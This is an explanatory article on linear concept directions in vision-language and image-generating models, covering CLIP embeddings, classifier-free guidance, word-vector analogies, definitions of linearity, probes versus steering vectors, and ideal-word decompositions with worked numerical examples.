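# Linear concept directions in vision-language and image-generating models

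## Background: how image-text models and image generators use vectors

A vision-language model is a neural network that handles images and text together, for instance by scoring how well a caption fits a photograph. An image-generating model produces new pictures, usually from a written prompt. Both kinds turn their inputs into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and do nearly all of their computation on those vectors. The vector a model computes for an image or text is called the embedding of that input. A vector computed at an intermediate layer is called an activation.

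Researchers have found that differences between some of these vectors roughly match relations between meanings. Adding the difference between two vectors to a third gives a result close to the vector for a fourth thing, which has the matching relation to the third. On this view, a concept such as "red" or "female" corresponds to a direction in the vector space. The idea became famous in 2013 through work on single words, and researchers have since applied it to models of whole sentences and images.

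### Vectors, angles and projections

A vector with two entries can be drawn as an arrow on a flat sheet. The vector (3, 4) runs three steps right and four steps up, and its length is 5 by the Pythagorean theorem. Vectors add entry by entry, so (3, 4) + (1, −2) = (4, 2). Embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but the same rules apply.

The inner product of two vectors is found by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. For example, (3, 4) · (4, 3) = 12 + 12 = 24. The inner product is zero when the vectors are at right angles, as (3, 4) and (−4, 3) are. It depends on the vectors' lengths as well as the angle between them, so researchers often divide it by both lengths to get the cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine similarity is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for vectors that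 point in opposite directions.

A subspace is the set of all vectors that can be made by scaling and adding a few chosen vectors. For example, the multiples of (1, 1) form a one-dimensional subspace, which is a diagonal line through the origin. Projecting a vector onto a subspace means finding the nearest point in it. The inner product of (3, 1) with (1, 1) is 4, and the inner product of (1, 1) with itself is 2, so the projection of (3, 1) onto the diagonal is 4 / 2 = 2 times (1, 1), or (2, 2). The remainder, (1, −1), is at right angles to the diagonal. Replacing the projection with (5, 5) and keeping the remainder gives (6, 4). If the diagonal stood for colour, this would change only the colour.

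### CLIP: images and captions in one space

The best-studied vision-language encoder is CLIP. Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI trained it on 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text. Each ends in a linear map into a shared space, and the model rescales every embedding to length 1. All embeddings therefore lie on a sphere, and the inner product of any two is their cosine similarity.

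Training is contrastive, which means that the model learns by telling true pairs from false ones. Each step takes a batch of N image-text pairs (32,768 in CLIP's case) and computes the similarity of every image to every text. Write x for image embeddings, y for text embeddings and t for a scale that the model learns. The loss for image i is then

−log [ exp(t xᵢ·yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(t xᵢ·yⱼ) ],

where the sum runs over all N texts in the batch. The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the true caption. A mirror-image term does the same for each text over all the images. Lowering the loss draws partners together and pushes apart the other N² − N combinations, about a billion per batch.

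A trained CLIP can sort pictures into categories without any further training. To tell dogs from cats, one embeds the picture and the captions "A photo of a dog." and "A photo of a cat.", then picks the caption more similar to the picture. Suppose that in two dimensions the picture sits at (0.6, 0.8), the dog caption at (0.8, 0.6) and the cat caption at (1, 0). The similarities are 0.96 and 0.6, and with a scale of 10 the dog caption gets about 97% of the probability. Radford and colleagues point out that this is a linear classifier whose weights come from the text encoder. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, their best model reached 76.2%, matching an older network trained on 1.28 million labelled examples. Averaging the embeddings of 80 differently worded prompts for each category, a simple form of vector arithmetic, added 3.5 percentage points over a single prompt.

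This does not establish whether individual concepts have their own directions. The model compares a caption with an image by taking the inner product of their vectors, but the vector for "a red car" could still lack a separate component for red that also appears in the vector for "a red house".

CLIP's training loss compares each image-text pair with others in the batch. *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) replaced this with a separate yes-or-no decision on each pair. The resulting model, SigLIP, did better than models trained with the original loss when batches were small, but the gap closed as batches grew. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) added caption writing and image-only training tasks. The DINO encoders are a useful comparison because they learn from images alone, so any concept direction in their embeddings must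 come from something other than captions. *M3Ret* (2025), a paper on medical image search, gives their training sets as 142 million images for DINOv2 and 1.7 billion for DINOv3.

### Diffusion models: pictures out of noise

A diffusion model learns to generate images by learning to clean them. During training, a program takes a real image and mixes in random noise:

noisy image = a × image + b × noise, with a² + b² = 1.

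A diffusion model is trained on images mixed with random noise, in proportions that range from almost no noise to almost pure noise. The network estimates the noise from the noisy image and the noise level, and training reduces the squared error of that estimate. To make a new image, the system starts from pure noise, then repeatedly estimates the noise and removes a little of it. In *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, Peebles and Xie (2022) defined 1,000 noise levels and used 250 denoising steps when they measured image quality. Like many systems, theirs works on a compressed version of the image, which reduces a 256 × 256 colour image from 196,608 numbers to 4,096. A separate decoder turns the result back into pixels.

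The same procedure can also be described using the score, which is the gradient of the log-probability of an image with respect to the image. The score points in the direction in which a small change increases the image's probability fastest. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes it as showing how to nudge samples toward more likely regions. If images were points on a plane, spread around the origin in a standard bell curve, the score at (3, 4) would be (−3, −4), which points back to the origin. Multiplying the estimated noise by a negative factor that depends on the noise level gives an estimate of the score. This estimate is a vector with as many entries as the image, and it differs at every noisy image the model passes through. A prompt therefore corresponds to a field of vectors, rather than to a single vector as in CLIP.

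For text-to-image generation the network also receives a representation of the prompt, often from a separate text encoder, and estimates the noise given that text. Most systems then exaggerate the influence of the text. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained one network to work with and without a condition, by randomly withholding the condition during training. At generation time the sampler runs the network both ways and combines the results:

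guided estimate = ε(no prompt) + s × [ε(prompt) − ε(no prompt)].

Here ε is the estimated noise and s is the guidance scale. Setting s = 1 gives the plain conditional model, and larger values go beyond it. By Bayes' rule, the log-probability of the prompt given the image equals the log-probability of the image given the prompt, minus that of the image alone, plus a constant. The difference in brackets therefore represents the direction that makes the image fit the prompt better. In a toy example with three classes on a plane, Ho and Salimans found that stronger guidance moved each class away from the others and concentrated it in a smaller region. Stronger guidance likewise makes generated images better and less varied.

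The derivation is exact only when the scores are exact, and a neural network's score estimates need not be the gradient of any function, as Ho and Salimans stress. Still, guidance is a routine use of arithmetic on model outputs. Subtracting two vectors isolates the prompt's contribution, and multiplying the difference strengthens it.

Many newer generators use flow matching. They connect noise and image with a straight line and train the network to estimate the velocity along it. *Representation Conditioning for Generation* (2026) treats diffusion and flow matching as instances of the same template. *Improving Classifier-Free Guidance of Flow Matching via Manifold Projection* (2026) keeps the form of the guidance formula but replaces noise with velocities.

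The network comes in two main designs. A U-Net is built from convolutions, small filters that slide over the image, so its design assumes from the start that neighbouring points belong together. It shrinks the image through a series of layers and then enlarges it again. A diffusion transformer, the design that Peebles and Xie introduced, cuts the compressed image into patches and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. With patches of 2 × 2, a compressed image of 32 × 32 becomes 256 items, each with its own vector at every layer. According to *oboro* (2025), a paper on a text-to-image system, the popular generators Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL used U-Nets, while Stable Diffusion 3 uses a transformer. In U-Nets the image layers usually look up information in a separate list of text vectors, while in the multimodal transformer that *UniVG* (2025) describes,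 text and image form one sequence. Anyone adding a direction to the activations must therefore choose where in the network to add it.

### King minus man plus woman

Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017) recount in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* that cognitive scientists had long pictured analogies as parallelograms. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) introduced the modern version in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*. They trained a language model, a network that predicts the next word, on 320 million words of broadcast news. The model learned one vector for each word in its vocabulary. The researchers gave it no explicit information about grammar or meaning, yet "apple" minus "apples" was close to "car" minus "cars", and "king" minus "man" plus "woman" was close to "queen".

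To measure this, they wrote 8,000 grammatical questions of the form "see is to saw as return is to what?" The method computes saw − see + return and picks the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result. It answered 39.6% of the questions correctly with their largest vectors, and 16.5% with the best vectors from an older technique trained on the same text. Random guessing would get a small fraction of a percent right.

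The test has a serious flaw, because most studies forbid the program to answer with any of the three words in the question. In *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, Linzen (2016) lifted this restriction for vectors from word2vec, a widely used method of learning them. The nearest word was then the third question word in 93% of cases, as if "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gave "king". Linzen also tried methods that should have failed. Taking the nearest neighbour of the third word, without using the offset, solved 70% of the plurals, and moving in the opposite direction solved 45%. Reversing the questions cut accuracy on American cities and their states from 69% to 17%, although only the sign of the offset changes.

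The ban on answering with a word from the question also distorts conclusions about bias in word vectors. If the question is "man is to doctor as woman is to what?", the program cannot answer "doctor", and *Fair is Better than Sensational* (2019) argues that its failure to do so should not be treated as evidence of bias.

Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, showed where the trouble lies. Leaving lengths aside, the score that makes "Beijing" the answer to "France is to Paris as China is to what?" splits into a sum:

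China·Beijing + (Paris − France)·(Beijing − China) + (Paris − France)·China.

Only the middle term measures whether the two offsets are parallel. It was almost always smaller than China·Beijing, which is large simply because related words lie close together. Parallel offsets also don't show that the vectors match each country with its own capital. If all countries are in one region and all capitals in another, the offset from France to Beijing is roughly parallel to the offset from China to Paris.

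To correct for this, they compared true pairs with shuffled ones and measured how often the true offsets were more parallel, with 0.5 as chance. word2vec scored 0.85 for inflections such as plurals, 0.68 for derived words, 0.56 for encyclopedic facts such as capitals, and 0.54 for relations such as synonymy. The regularity is therefore real, but it is strong for grammar and weak for much of meaning. Results also depend on which questions are asked. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, note that GloVe, another set of word vectors, had a reported accuracy of 75% on analogy tests but fell below 30% on a larger set. Any experiment that adds vectors and then looks for the nearest image or caption can go wrong in the same way and needs the same kind of control.

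### Why sentences and images are a harder case

A word-vector model stores one fixed vector per word, and training on millions of sentences can arrange these vectors in a regular pattern. CLIP's text encoder instead computes a new embedding for each string, and every word can affect what every other word contributes. The embeddings of "green house" and "green car" therefore need not share the same component for "green". *Linear Spaces of Meanings* (Trager, Perera and colleagues, 2023), which looks for such reusable components and calls them "ideal words", also points out a geometric obstacle. CLIP's embeddings lie on a sphere, but the sum of two embeddings generally does not. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have length 1, but their sum has length 1.41.

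The pattern would be even more surprising with images, because no fixed change to the pixels means "red". Painting a car red alters different pixels from painting a house red, in different shapes and under different light. CLIP's loss rewards matching images with text correctly, but it has no term that would make the two changes parallel in vector space. In *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2023) edit a text-to-image generator's score one concept at a time. They likewise see nothing obvious in the design of such generators that would encourage arithmetic structure.

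The main question is whether changing one concept shifts a model's vectors in the same way regardless of what else the image or sentence contains. If the shift is only partly consistent, a further question is for which concepts, in which models and over what range of images vector arithmetic is reliable.

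## What "linear" can mean

Suppose that changing a blue car to red and changing a blue house to red both shift a model's embedding. The two shifts could be identical, they could share a direction but differ in length, or they could have in common only that both end on the "red" side of some boundary. Researchers have called all three patterns linear, although they support different uses of vector arithmetic.

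Some notation makes the differences exact. Write h(red, car) for the embedding of an image or text of a red car. Colour and object are factors, which means dimensions of variation with several possible values. A counterfactual pair consists of two inputs that differ in one concept only, such as a blue car and the same car in red. The difference between their embeddings is

Δ(car) = h(red, car) − h(blue, car).

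### Five definitions

Linear separability means that some weight vector w and number b satisfy

w·h + b > 0 for every red input, and w·h + b < 0 for every blue one.

In two dimensions, red and blue things are linearly separable if a straight line can be drawn with all the red things on one side and all the blue things on the other. A linear probe is a classifier that learns such a boundary from labelled examples. Linear separability depends only on which side each point lies on, and puts no condition on the path from a blue car to a red one.

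Directional linearity does concern that path. It means that a single vector v, the concept direction, satisfies

Δ(object) = αv for every object, where the number α may depend on the object.

The arrows from blue things to their red counterparts are then all parallel but may differ in length. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, require α to be positive, so every arrow points from blue towards red. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, which sets out definitions for image encoders, allow any real α, so an arrow may also point backwards. The positive version is more useful, because without it an edit along the "red" direction could make some things bluer.

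Additive linearity fixes the lengths too:

Δ(object) = v for every object.

The blue car, red car, red house and blue house are now the corners of a parallelogram. If the shift from blue to any colour is the same for every object, then each embedding splits into a part that depends only on the colour and a part that depends only on the object:

h(colour, object) = m + u(colour) + u(object),

where m is the mean of all the embeddings. This is an additive decomposition. Whatever it leaves over is the interaction term, the part that depends on the combination.

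Subspace linearity is a looser condition. All the differences that belong to one factor lie in a fixed concept subspace, which has fewer dimensions than the whole space. They resemble the hands of a clock, which can point to any hour but never leave the face. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, mention the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. No single direction captures a circle, but a plane does. (Park and colleagues also speak of a "subspace", but theirs has one dimension and a fixed sign, so it is directional linearity in the terms used here.)

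The last definition concerns whole embeddings instead of differences. An embedding is a sparse sum if

h = b + x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + … + xₙdₙ,

with nearly all the coefficients xᵢ equal to zero. One can picture a few arrows laid end to end, chosen from a large stock. The stock, or dictionary, may hold many more directions than the space has dimensions. Sparse autoencoders are networks that learn such a dictionary from data.

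### Which claims imply which

Additive linearity is the strongest of the conditions on differences. It implies directional linearity, with α = 1 throughout. Directional linearity implies subspace linearity because, with n colours, the shifts from one colour to each of the others span at most n − 1 dimensions, and every other shift is a difference of two of these. An additive decomposition is also a sparse sum of one colour vector and one object vector. But a sparse sum need not be additive, since a dictionary with separate entries for "red car" and "red house" gives sparse sums and has no direction for red.

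Separability stands apart from the rest. Four points are enough to show a probe that works perfectly where no common direction exists:

| | Blue | Red | Shift from blue to red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | (0, 0) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| House | (0, 1) | (1, −1) | (1, −2) |

A probe with w = (1, 0) and b = −0.5 gives −0.5 for both blue objects and +0.5 for both red ones. But the shifts from blue to red for the car and the house have a cosine similarity of −0.6, an angle of about 127 degrees. Adding the car's shift to the blue house gives (1, 3), four units from the red house. Adding the average shift, (1, 0), takes the blue car to (1, 0) and the blue house to (1, 1), each two units from its real red counterpart. The probe labels both of these results red, so an experimenter who judged the edit by the probe alone would conclude that it had fully succeeded.

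A concept can also have a common direction but no probe that detects it. If a blue car is at 0 on a line, a blue house is at 1, and "red" adds 1 to each, then the red car lands where the blue house is, and no probe can tell their colours apart. A common direction guarantees a probe if every α is positive and the direction has some component outside the subspace in which the other factors vary. The probe can then use that component alone.

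Sonthalia and colleagues note that separability holds for many modern image encoders. The informative tests for vector arithmetic are therefore those of directional and additive linearity.

### Reading a concept and changing it

A probe maps a vector h to a number, w·h, while an edit maps h to another vector, h + v. A computer stores both w and v as lists of, say, 768 numbers, but they are different kinds of object and generally transform differently when the coordinates change.

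Suppose we replace every activation h in a network with Ah, where A is an invertible matrix, and change the next layer to undo this. The network's outputs stay the same. The displacement v becomes Av, since A(h + v) = Ah + Av. To give the same scores as the old probe w, the new probe w′ must satisfy w′·(Ah) = w·h for every h, so w′ = A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse transpose of A.

For a worked example, let the first coordinate stand for colour and the second for size, and start with v = w = (1, 0). Let A send (x, y) to (2x + y, y). Written by rows,

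A = [2 1; 0 1] and A⁻ᵀ = [0.5 0; −0.5 1].

The displacement becomes v′ = (2, 0), and the probe becomes w′ = (0.5, −0.5). The input (3, 4), which had a probe score of 3, moves to (10, 4), and its score is still 5 − 2 = 3. But the two vectors, which used to coincide, are now 45 degrees apart. If someone adds w′ to an activation to increase the colour value, the effect in the original coordinates is (0.5, −0.5), so colour goes up by half a unit and size also changes, falling by half a unit.

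Yao and colleagues prove the general point. In two or more dimensions, the only rule for converting probes into displacements that is consistent under every invertible A is the useless rule that always returns zero. An inner product supplies a better rule, but this one is consistent only under rotations and reflections, or under uniform rescaling as well if lengths don't matter. Even so, they point out, some studies add probe weights to activations as if they were steering vectors. (Steering means changing a model's output by adding a vector to its activations.)

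The vectors for reading and changing a concept can differ but still come from the same structure. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, modelled sentences such as "the actor will see the chef" as a sum of terms, each combining a word's vector with a vector for its grammatical role. Replacing one subject with another shifts the sum by the same vector whatever the rest of the sentence, because the other terms cancel. Reading the subject takes a different vector, whose inner product is 1 with the subject's role vector and 0 with the other role vectors. For example, if two role vectors were (1, 0) and (1, 1), the vector for reading the first would be (1, −1). This model accounted for over 90% of the variance in the sentence-embedding models they tested and over 60% in the large language models.

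*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports that either of the two abilities can occur without the other in language models. It cites earlier work that found more than 800 nearly orthogonal vectors which all produced the same behaviour. A successful edit therefore does not show that the edited direction is the one the model itself uses. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) similarly concludes that a steering vector that works is a "control handle" and may mix several concepts.

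### Three ways to estimate a direction

The simplest estimator is the difference of means, which subtracts the average embedding of inputs without the concept from the average embedding of inputs with it. The calculation needs no inner product, and a change of coordinates turns the result from v into Av, so the result is a displacement. According to EleutherAI's *diff in means*, this direction also matters for reading, because neutralising it is necessary and sufficient to remove all linearly readable information about a yes-or-no concept.

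Probe weights usually point somewhere else. Suppose that the concept shifts the mean by δ = (1, 0), and that unrelated variation has the covariance matrix Σ = [2 1; 1 1], which means that the two coordinates tend to rise and fall together. When both groups follow bell curves with this covariance, the best linear classifier has weights

w = Σ⁻¹δ = (1, −1).

The concept has no effect on the second coordinate, but the probe subtracts that coordinate because it reveals part of the noise in the first. This helps with classification but makes w a poor estimate of how the concept moves the embedding. Multiplying w by the covariance matrix corrects this: Σw = (2 − 1, 1 − 1) = (1, 0). Brain-imaging researchers use the same correction, which *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* credits to Haufe and co-workers.

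Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, compared differences of means with probe weights in image classifiers. They added timestamps to pictures of skin lesions, brightened some X-rays of hands, and swapped body parts on computer-drawn birds. This gave them pairs of images with and without a concept, so they could measure the true shift in activation for each pair. In all 13 convolutional layers of one network, and on all three datasets, the difference of means was closer to the true shift, while the probe weights separated the two groups better. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) reports a similar result for true and false statements in language models. Classifiers built from differences of means were about as accurate as ordinary probes, and their directions had more effect on what the model wrote.

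The difference of means can mix concepts that tend to occur together. Suppose "red" shifts an embedding by (1, 0) and "apple" by (0, 1). If 80% of the red pictures in a collection show apples and only 20% of the others do, the difference of means for "red" is (1, 0.6). Averaging over counterfactual pairs avoids this. Without pairs, one can estimate all the concept directions at once by regression. *ConceptBasis* (Zhou and Gerych, 2026) did this for 256 visual concepts, using small trainable networks on top of a frozen SigLIP 2. Joint regression cut the typical overlap between two directions, measured as a root-mean-square cosine, from 0.171 to 0.111.

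Zhou and Gerych then added up the directions for ten attributes of a picture and used the sum to search for that picture among 278. It came in the top five 57.5% of the time with joint regression and 57.2% with differences of means, so cleaner estimates alone hardly helped. The figure rose to 72.8% when they also trained the small networks to make the directions orthogonal. Some of the overlap was evidently in the embeddings, so better statistics could not remove it. Differences of means worked best for detecting a single concept in a picture. They ranked a picture with the concept above one without it about 91% of the time, against 87% for the full method, presumably because correlated concepts are useful clues, as an apple is to redness.

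Principal components are the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Finding them requires no labels, but it does require an inner product, because variance is compared along directions of equal length. If the variance is 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second, the first axis is the top component. Tripling the second coordinate raises its variance to 9 and makes the second axis the top component. A large component need not match any concept, and some have little use. *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise* (2026) found that projecting out 164 of one CLIP model's 768 dimensions changed its top-five accuracy on ImageNet only from 91.2% to 91.1%.

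| Estimator | After a change of coordinates A | Needs an inner product? | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Av | No | Concepts that occur together |
| Probe weights, no penalty | A⁻ᵀw | No | Compensation for unrelated variation |
| Probe weights, penalty on their length | Predictable only if A is a rotation or reflection | Yes | As above, plus the scale of each coordinate |
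| Principal components | Predictable only if A is a rotation or reflection, with or without uniform rescaling | Yes | Large variation from other causes |

### The causal inner product

Much of this debate goes back to Park and colleagues, who asked how parallel differences, probes and steering are related in a language model. Their model turns a context x, such as "Long live the", into a vector λ(x), and stores a vector γ(y) for each possible next word y. The probability of y is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)).

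Suppose that the word vectors for male-female pairs all differ along one direction g, so that γ(queen) − γ(king) = αg. It follows that

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king)) = α λ(x)·g.

So the direction g that separates the word vectors is automatically a probe for the context vectors. Park and colleagues consider it better than a trained probe in one respect. If French text were disproportionately about men, a trained probe could pick up on that correlation, but g would not.

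Changing the concept requires adding another vector, l, to the context. It must satisfy l·g > 0, so that "queen" becomes more likely relative to "king". It must also have an inner product of zero with the direction of every concept that can vary independently of gender. Language is one such concept, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations of language and gender. Adding l therefore does not change the odds of "roi" against "king".

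Each concept thus has two vectors, and training does not determine how to get from one to the other. If every γ becomes Aγ and every λ becomes A⁻ᵀλ, all the probabilities stay the same while the angles between word vectors change. Park and colleagues therefore choose an inner product by its meaning: concepts that can vary freely of each other should be orthogonal. They assume that such concepts are uncorrelated in a word drawn at random from the vocabulary. If C is the covariance matrix of the word vectors, this leads to

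⟨g, g′⟩ = gᵀC⁻¹g′ and l = C⁻¹g.

They call this a causal inner product. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) explains that it is equivalent to whitening the word vectors, which means rescaling them until they spread equally in every direction, and then taking the ordinary inner product. After whitening, g and l point in the same direction.

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in the language model LLaMA-2, most of them grammatical. For each word pair, they computed the concept direction from the other pairs and checked how well the pair's own difference lined up with it. Real pairs lined up much better than random ones for every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts. This is good evidence that the differences for a concept tend to point in a similar direction, which is a much weaker claim than that they are exactly parallel. The French-to-Spanish direction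 also separated French from Spanish Wikipedia text, but the male-female direction did not. When the prompt was "Long live the", adding increasing amounts of the male-female vector made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five.

The orthogonality result is less convincing. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions have a typical cosine of only about 1/√4096, or 0.016. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the reported orthogonalities appear practically everywhere, "even at places they should not". A near-zero cosine between gender and language is therefore weak evidence that the model represents them separately. The alignment of word pairs does not have this problem, because random directions would show almost no alignment.

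The theory also covers only concepts with a natural opposite. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park et al. extended it to concepts without one, such as "is an animal", using more than 900 concepts.

### A family of claims

Yao and colleagues conclude that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of claims, and that researchers have to say which one they mean. They say a complete claim names an object (a displacement, a probe, a subspace), the procedure that produces it, the property claimed for it, and the changes of coordinates that count as redescription. Those changes should preserve the property. Every invertible linear change preserves spans and ranks. Only rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling preserve angles, and only rotations and reflections preserve lengths.

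None of the five definitions above needs an inner product, but the usual evidence for them does. For the four points in the earlier table, shrinking the second coordinate to a tenth of its size changes the two shifts to (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2) and raises their cosine similarity from −0.6 to 0.92. The shifts are still not parallel, and no change of coordinates could make them parallel, but it is now roughly true to call them "nearly parallel", which was plainly false before.

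Claims can also shift within a single study. Yao and colleagues cite work by Arditi and others on refusal in language models, which used one difference-of-means vector in two ways. The effect of adding the vector to the activations depends on its length, while the effect of projecting it out depends only on the line it lies on. Both edits worked, but that alone does not show that they concern the same object.

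One can reply that a trained network has one particular set of weights, so its angles are facts about that network even if other weights could compute the same function. Yao and colleagues accept this, but add that researchers should show that the angles are stable across training runs before generalising from them. In some parts of a network, even stable angles are not a property of what the network computes. Transformers compare "query" and "key" vectors by inner products, and in the standard design, multiplying the queries by an invertible matrix and the keys by its inverse transpose does not change the output.

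In their 2026 survey, Lee and colleagues object instead that the hypothesis is hard to refute. The strong version, that every feature is a direction, already has counterexamples such as the days of the week, which form a circle. No counterexample can refute the weak version, that some features are directions, because its defenders can always say they didn't mean that feature. Lee and colleagues therefore ask researchers to specify the model, the location inside it, the feature and the data distribution for each claim. A model trained on the board game Othello shows why the feature matters. Linear probes for "black" and "white" pieces reached only 62–75% accuracy, but probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99%.

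Lee and colleagues also distinguish whether a linear map can recover the feature from whether the model uses it, so that an intervention changes the output accordingly. This is an improvement, but their first criterion is close to separability, and the four-point example would meet it. Anyone who wants to add and subtract concepts should therefore also say whether they claim the differences are parallel, equal or confined to a subspace.

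### What carries over to image-text models

Lee and colleagues stress that Park's theory applies only to a language model's last layer. CLIP's last layer also scores pairs by an inner product, but it first rescales the vectors to length 1, which removes most of the freedom to change coordinates. For example, if an image vector and a text vector both equal (1, 0), applying the matrices from the worked example before rescaling turns them into (2, 0) and (0.5, −0.5), and their cosine similarity falls from 1 to 0.71. Only rotations and reflections, with or without uniform scaling, preserve all the similarities. Cosines between final CLIP embeddings are therefore better grounded than cosines between a language model's word vectors. Cosines between activations inside a diffusion model or a multimodal language model lack this grounding wherever a later layer can undo a change of coordinates.

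Park's result about probes applies directly to CLIP, whose caption embeddings already act as the weights of a linear classifier. The embedding of "a red car" minus that of "a blue car" is a probe for images, but it need not equal the displacement between the corresponding image embeddings. If the caption embeddings differ by (1, 0) and the image embeddings by (1, 2), the probe registers the change correctly even though the two vectors are 63 degrees apart. Text and image embeddings also occupy separate regions of the shared space, which is known as the modality gap. *SCoCCA* (2026) notes that a linear boundary can divide them.

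The causal inner product is harder to transfer. Its covariance matrix comes from a fixed vocabulary in which every word counts once. CLIP accepts any string, so the matrix would depend on the choice of captions, and in ordinary captions colours and objects are correlated. Images and texts would also each have their own covariance matrix.

Rescaling to length 1 also limits exact additivity. If h and h + v both have length 1, then h·v = −|v|²/2, so all starting points h must have the same inner product with the shift v. In the plane, the shift (1.2, 0) takes (−0.6, 0.8) to (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8) to (0.6, −0.8), but it takes every other point of the circle off the circle. On spheres in higher dimensions, more starting points satisfy this condition, but it still applies.

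A more practical obstacle is the lack of counterfactual pairs. Two photographs, or even two handwritten digits, rarely differ in only one concept. In a study of 46 image encoders, Sonthalia and colleagues paired each image that has one value of a concept with an image that has another, minimizing the total distance between paired embeddings. This assumes that nearby embeddings agree on everything except that concept, and it relies on Euclidean distance from the start. Captions are easier because "a blue car" and "a red car" differ in exactly one word.

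## Adding concept vectors: ideal words in CLIP

Captions allow a test of additivity on a complete grid, because one can write a caption for every combination of a colour and an object. Trager and colleagues tested CLIP's text encoder this way. They took a factored set of concepts, such as {blue, red, green} × {bike, house}, and embedded all six captions. They then measured how close each caption's vector comes to the sum of a vector for its colour and a vector for its object.

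### Splitting a grid of embeddings into parts

Suppose there are k factors and factor i has nᵢ values. Trager and colleagues call a set of embeddings decomposable if every embedding is a sum with one vector for each factor:

h(z₁, …, zₖ) = a(z₁) + … + a(zₖ).

This is additive linearity for any number of factors. The parts of such a sum are not unique. If we add (5, 5) to every colour vector and subtract (5, 5) from every object vector, all the sums stay the same, so a(green) means nothing by itself. The remedy is to take out the mean m of all the embeddings and require the vectors of each factor to sum to zero:

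h(z₁, …, zₖ) = m + u(z₁) + … + u(zₖ).

Only one set of vectors now fits, and these are the ideal words. Each is defined relative to the options in the grid. The ideal word for "green" is a displacement from the average of blue, red and green, so it would change if we added yellow.

Because the vectors of factor i sum to zero, they span at most nᵢ − 1 dimensions. The mean adds one more, so a decomposable set spans at most

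1 + (n₁ − 1) + … + (nₖ − 1)

dimensions. For three colours and two objects the limit is 4, while six arbitrary vectors can span 6. For 115 attributes and 245 objects it is 359, although there are 28,175 combinations. Arbitrary vectors would almost never be so orderly, and real embeddings are not exactly decomposable either. The practical task is therefore to find the nearest decomposable set.

That turns out to need only averages. Take the squared error, summed over all the combinations, and set its derivative with respect to u(green) to zero. The errors of all the green captions must then sum to zero. Each object occurs exactly once with green and the object vectors sum to zero, so they drop out, which leaves

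u(green) = (average of all the green captions) − m.

The same holds for every other value. Ideal words don't depend on which inner product defines the error, an advantage they share with differences of means. In statistical terms, ideal words are the main effects of an analysis of variance.

### A worked example, and what the sum leaves out

Take four embeddings in the plane:

| | Car | House | Average |
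|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (1, 1) |
| Green | (2, 2) | (0, 6) | (1, 4) |
| Average | (2, 1) | (0, 4) | (1, 2.5) |

The mean is (1, 2.5). Subtracting it from the average of the green row gives u(green) = (0, 1.5), and subtracting it from the average of the house column gives u(house) = (−1, 1.5). The predicted green house is

(1, 2.5) + (0, 1.5) + (−1, 1.5) = (0, 5.5).

The real one is at (0, 6), which leaves a residual of (0, 0.5). The other three residuals also have length 0.5, so the squared errors add up to 1. The squared distances of the four points from their mean add up to 23, so the sums account for about 96% of the variation (R² = 1 − 1/23 ≈ 0.96).

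The residual is the interaction term, the part that depends on the combination of colour and object, so no choice of separate colour and object vectors can remove it. Here, going from red to green shifts the car's embedding by (0, 2) and the house's by (0, 4), but the additive model has to use (0, 3) for both. An edit with this vector moves the car 50% too far and the house 25% too little. R² is still high because most of the variation comes from the difference between cars and houses and the average effect of colour. A high R² therefore doesn't guarantee that one can change a single concept accurately. With three factors, each pair can have its own interaction term, and so can the triple. *Compositional Structures in Neural Embedding and Interaction Decompositions* (2024) takes its title from this expansion.

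Words in real captions interact because the meaning of one can depend on another. "Green house" can mean a house painted green but also suggests a greenhouse, while "green car" has no such second meaning. Trager and colleagues therefore allow weighted averages, in which some objects count for more than others. If "house" gets nearly all the weight in the example, u(green) approaches (0, 2) and the prediction for the green house becomes almost exact, but the predicted green car moves to about (2, 3), one unit from the real one. Changing the weights changes which combinations the additive model gets right, but it does not remove the interaction.

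### Do real captions split this way?

Trager and colleagues used the ViT-L/14 version of CLIP to embed the phrases "a photo of a car" and "a photo of a house", with each object described as red, blue or pink. When projected into three dimensions, the six embeddings formed a rough triangular prism, as expected if the vectors for color and object add. When one factor was the choice between "a photo of a" and "a picture of a", the prism was squashed, which makes sense because this choice hardly affects the meaning.

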